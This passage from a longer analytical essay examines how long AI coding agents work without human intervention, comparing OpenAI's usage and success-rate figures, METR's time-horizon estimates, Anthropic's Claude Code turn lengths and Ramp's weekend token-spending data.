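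Spending rose much faster than runtime. Between the two reports, average runtime rose by 84%, while the value of the median researcher's use roughly quadrupled. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson found that the value of use grew at a similar rate. Comparing an average with a median is risky, but the difference suggests that each hour of agent work became more expensive. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI says that shifts to more expensive models and changes in how the agents work could have contributed, so a rise in spending doesn't show that agents ran for longer.

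The 90th percentile of researchers' daily use was $23,000, so one researcher in ten used more, although a TechRadar article describes them as using "up to $23,000 a day" (Udinmwen, 2026). At list prices, that comes to $460,000 over 20 working days, which few outside companies would pay for one employee. OpenAI's own costs may be much lower, and The Rundown AI notes that they can't be worked out from list prices. The difference in cost could explain part of the gap between OpenAI's staff and its customers, but not the large differences among the researchers. Fortune (2026), reporting on the September figures, describes a few people who have learned to use many agents and a majority who use them sparingly.

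### Did the agents finish the work?

OpenAI also estimated how often agents complete researchers' tasks without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Unlike runtime, these rates don't rise when an agent runs for hours and then fails.

OpenAI acknowledges that researchers may also have learned which tasks to delegate. Success varied widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

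As a rough estimate from these two rates, shifting 10% of all tasks from writing this kind of code to monitoring would raise the overall success rate by 5.4 percentage points. About 43% of tasks would have to shift to produce the whole 23-point rise for two-to-four-hour tasks. That seems too large a change for the mix of these two kinds of work to be the only cause, though researchers could also have chosen easier tasks within each kind.

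An agent monitoring something like a training run can add many agent-hours while doing little work, since the run may last for days. OpenAI's September report found that monitoring was among the uses that grew notably between January and August, so some of the growth in runtime may come from agents that mostly wait.

Large tasks also often take more than one stretch of unsupervised work. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. If each intervention starts a new turn, those tasks would appear in a log of turn lengths as shorter runs.

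## Two comparisons: METR's capability tests and Ramp's spending data

Anthropic's report compares its longest turns with METR's test of what models can do. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours about half the time, while the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic concludes that people give models less freedom than the models can handle, which it calls a deployment overhang. Ramp, which issues corporate cards and tracks business spending, has data for a different check. If agents mostly work without people, businesses should use a lot of AI on days when their staff are off.

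### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable times, it uses expert estimates. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of speeding up a trading program by rewriting parts of it for graphics chips, which takes programmers about eight hours.

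METR then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve relating its success rate to the human time *t*:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^β)

*H* is the 50% time horizon, and β measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *H* is 4 hours 50 minutes and β is 1, the agent succeeds on 50% of tasks of that length, 80% of 73-minute tasks and 90% of 32-minute tasks.

An agent with a 50% success rate overall can be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. METR found that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who can tell which tasks suit the agent can therefore do much better than 50%.

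### From five hours to a working week

METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein. The February estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because the model could already do most of the tasks. METR had just increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and by May it warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

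In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports results from a new set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

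The models did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, Opus 4.5's horizon could be anywhere from about two to 11 hours.

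Between late September and early January, the 99.9th percentile of Claude Code's turn lengths grew by a factor of 1.8. The horizon, which doubles every 3.6 months, would grow by a factor of about 1.85 over the same period. Latent Space calls the two trends "directionally similar". But the percentile then fell slightly, and one match over three months could easily be a coincidence. If the percentile had kept growing at the same pace, it would have reached almost six hours by mid-November 2026. Anthropic hasn't published a figure that would show whether it did, but the 99th percentile in the Washington traces fell as newer models became more common.

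### Five hours of work in a 42-minute turn

Horizons are measured in human time and turns in machine time, so comparing them requires knowing how much faster agents are than people on METR's tasks. METR says only that agents are "several times" faster, because their speed varies greatly with the company running the model and how the agent is set up. The table shows what different speeds would imply.

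| Agent's speed relative to a person | Human work in a 42-minute turn | Agent's time for a task of 4 h 50 min |
|---|---|---|
| Same speed | 42 min | 4 h 50 min |
| 3 times | 2 h 6 min | 1 h 37 min |
| 5 times | 3 h 30 min | 58 min |
| 7 times | 4 h 54 min | 41 min |
| 10 times | 7 h | 29 min |

If the model worked seven times as fast as a human, it could complete a task at its horizon in a 42-minute turn, and the apparent gap would disappear. Given the uncertainty in the horizon estimate, the speed needed could be anywhere from three to 16 times human speed.

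Anthropic warns that the figures are "not directly comparable", partly for this reason. METR also tests models without human interaction or real consequences, while Claude Code's turns end when the agent asks a question or the user interrupts. Anthropic adds in a footnote, "We do not attempt to reason across these metrics", but the report does so when it says that together they suggest people give models less latitude than the models can handle.

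The comparison also assumes that people have five-hour jobs and hand them over in a single request. A developer may split such a job into a plan, a first version and several corrections. The agent then does all five hours of work, but no single turn is long. Many other developers have only small things to fix.

### How models do on real work

An agent that fails half the time may not be ready for more freedom. If β is 1, Opus 4.5 would have to be limited to tasks that take a person at most 73 minutes for it to succeed 80% of the time. At five times human speed, it would finish the longest of these in about 15 minutes.

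Success also falls when the work is less tidy than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The Rundown AI reported OpenAI's estimates of how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without help, which allow a rough comparison. The horizons below come from fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's success rates, treating two-to-four-hour tasks as 2.8 hours long and four-to-eight-hour tasks as 5.7 hours long.

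| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2.2 h |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

By October, the best models had a horizon of around 40 hours on METR's tests, about 18 times the figure implied for OpenAI's own work. The 80% row is less reliable because it lies far outside the range of the data, but Naam (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimates the 80% horizon on real work at roughly 9 minutes inside Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The horizons he infers from the same models' benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

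If these figures applied to Claude Code, its longest turns would already exceed what models can reliably do, which would be the opposite of an overhang. A 42-minute turn at five times human speed equals three and a half hours of human work, and on the March curve agents would complete only about one in five tasks that long without help.

OpenAI's researchers probably assign harder work than most users do, though. Some of their tasks may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which makes its horizon look much shorter. A failed first attempt can still be useful if the researcher only has to correct it.

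Epoch AI also found a gap between models' benchmark scores and their performance at real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, met the standard it expects of an employee.

Any unused capacity may lie mostly in shorter tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for the AIs hardly changes as tasks go from 2 to 30 minutes of human work, then rises steadily. At five times human speed, the median Claude Code turn of 45 seconds does about four minutes of human work. Fithian's result suggests that people could hand over half-hour tasks, which would take the agent about six minutes, with little more risk of failure, but that five-hour tasks would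 be riskier.

### Success among Anthropic's staff

Anthropic also cites its own staff's use of Claude Code as evidence of an overhang. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while they intervened less.

A success rate can double only if it starts at 50% or less, so in August Claude Code failed on at least half of these tasks. If the rate rose from 20% to 40%, for example, Claude Code was still failing on most of them in December. Anthropic doesn't publish the rates, so it's hard to know how much more freedom the agent could have handled.

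The fall in interventions from 5.4 to 3.3 per session is also ambiguous. If the average session shrank from ten turns to six, staff intervened about as often per turn as before. If sessions stayed the same length, staff did intervene less often, but that means they were already using more of the model's capacity. Neither figure measures the overhang, which is the capacity they weren't using.

The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, with tasks weighted by human working time. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The increase could be an overhang closing as people learned what existing models could do, but Anthropic also released better models in those six months.

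Anthropic's remaining evidence is that people use similar models very differently. OpenAI's staff delegate far more to Codex than its customers do, which suggests that many customers could delegate more if they had the same training, budget and kind of work. A direct test would randomly assign real jobs to be done by the same model either in a single uninterrupted turn or with the usual human input. If the uninterrupted turns produced equally good results, that would show that the human input wasn't needed and that the overhang is real.

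### Estimating the human time in a real turn

A February 2026 METR study suggests a way to put turns and time horizons on the same scale. It used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January. GPT-5 read a compressed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts of the work.

METR compared these estimates with the time its staff spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message. The work would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI, depending on the person. METR considers this a soft upper limit on the real productivity gain, partly because people use AI for work they wouldn't otherwise have done. For one employee, such work made up about 47% of the estimated human time in a sample of eight pull requests.

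METR divided the time the work would have taken a person by the time the person spent active with the agent, so these ratios don't measure how fast the agent works. Suppose a developer types one prompt, the agent runs for 40 minutes, and the result would have taken her five hours. She was active in one ten-minute window, so METR's ratio is 30, but the agent worked at only 7.5 times her speed. Running several agents at once raises the ratio further. The employee with the highest ratio had an average of at least 2.3 main agents running, compared with 1.5 or fewer for everyone else.

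Anthropic could use the same method but divide by the length of the turn. It would take a few hundred turns of about 42 minutes, have a model estimate how long each would take a human, and compare the estimates with the horizon of the model that did the work. A typical turn would be far below the horizon if it contained 40 minutes of human work, but just below it if it contained five hours.

METR's judge is accurate enough to tell those two cases apart, because they differ by a factor of seven and its estimates were, on average, within a factor of two to three of 34 estimates by staff. It couldn't reliably distinguish three hours from five. Averaging many turns would reduce random errors, but it wouldn't correct for the judge's estimates usually being higher than the staff's. That bias would make the overhang look smaller than it is.

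### Runs of more than 30 hours

Companies also publicise single runs far longer than any of these percentiles. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it said it had seen the model stay focused on complex tasks for more than 30 hours. That is at least 72 times as long as the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code at the time, which lasted under 25 minutes.

Both figures can be right. If turns twice as long are a quarter as common, about one turn in five million would last 30 hours. GitHub Copilot's agent handled 95 million turns from American users in one week. At that rate, about 18 of them would have lasted 30 hours. If the tail were instead exponential, with a mean of 30 minutes, practically none would have.

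A record shows that a run of that length is possible, at least under the conditions in which it happened. METR notes in its transcript study that a single impressive demonstration is evidence of capability. But the company chooses which run to publicise, and readers don't learn how many attempts failed. A 30-hour run may also consist of many turns or include hours of waiting.

### Why Sunday use fell

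Ramp's data suggest that most business use of AI still follows the working week. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Ramp's economist Kharazian (2026) reports that Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Card payments on Ramp have almost the same pattern, with 6.5% on Sundays. Kharazian infers that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

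If AI use were spread evenly over the week, Sunday would have 14.3% of it. We can use this figure to estimate how much use might come from agents that run around the clock, but the estimate depends on how much people themselves use AI on Sundays.

| Sunday's share of use by staff | Around-the-clock share, late 2025 | Around-the-clock share, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5%, as for card payments | 42% | None |
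| 5% | 52% | 14% |
| 3% | 60% | 29% |

The match with card payments is weak evidence of how much AI use is autonomous. On Sundays people pay for meals and travel, and software companies charge for subscriptions, so there's no reason to expect office work with AI to follow the same pattern. If staff do only 3% of their AI work on Sundays, agents running around the clock could account for over a quarter of all AI use.

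The fall in Sunday's share is harder to dismiss, since the around-the-clock share drops in every row. But a falling share doesn't mean that these agents did less. The drop in the middle row would also occur if the agents' use stayed the same while everyone else's grew about 6.6 times. Total Sunday use rose if weekly use grew by more than 56%, which seems likely given how fast businesses have been adopting AI.

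A changing mix of customers could produce this pattern. Startups may have run automated jobs all week in 2025, while larger companies that joined Ramp or began using AI later may have used it mostly at their desks. The figure could also have changed because a few customers with very high token use left. Kharazian doesn't give the sample size or break the figures down by customer, so readers can't rule out either explanation. Following a fixed group of equally weighted customers would help test both.

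The Christmas holidays explain only a little of the fall. People use less AI on weekdays during the holidays, which raises Sunday's share for the last quarter. If weekday use halved for two of the quarter's 13 weeks, a normal Sunday share of 6.3% would rise to about 7%, still well below 9.8%.

Token counts also give coding agents much more weight than other uses, because these agents reread so much stored context. If more employees began using coding agents on weekdays, Sunday's share would fall even if companies ran as many automated jobs at weekends as before.

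### Long runs that start on weekdays

A run can be very long without reaching the weekend. A job started at 5 p.m. on Friday has to run for more than 31 hours to use any tokens on Sunday. An eight-hour run that starts on Tuesday evening and finishes overnight adds only to the weekday total.

Even unsupervised agents can do most of their work on weekdays. Foundation's Edge, a commenter on Kharazian's post, points out that customers send most of their requests on weekdays. An agent that resolved every support ticket by itself would therefore use most of its tokens from Monday to Friday. Sunday's share depends on when work arrives, so it doesn't show whether anyone supervised the agent.

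Another commenter, State of Play, suggests that companies may let agents work unsupervised only after the agents prove accurate. The number of agents could then grow much faster than the number allowed to work unsupervised, and most use would stay within working hours even as autonomous use increased.

The longest turns can also get longer without much effect on total use. Suppose the average Claude Code turn lasts two minutes, token use is proportional to time, and turns twice as long are a quarter as common. Turns beyond the 99.9th percentile then last, on average, twice as long as the turn at that percentile. They account for 2.5% of agent time, and so of tokens, when the percentile is 25 minutes and about 4.4% when it is 45.

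Even if all the added time were spread evenly over the week, Sunday's share of total use would rise by only about 0.15 percentage points. The effect would be larger if run time were as concentrated as it seems to be in Copilot, but a modest increase in ordinary weekday use could still hide it. The 99.9th percentile can therefore nearly double while total AI use still follows office hours.

Ramp could test for unattended work more directly by publishing token use by hour of the day. An increase between midnight and 5 a.m. on weekdays, at companies whose staff all work in nearby time zones, would show that agents were running while people slept. Comparing those hours with the previous afternoon would help distinguish long jobs started by staff from scheduled ones.
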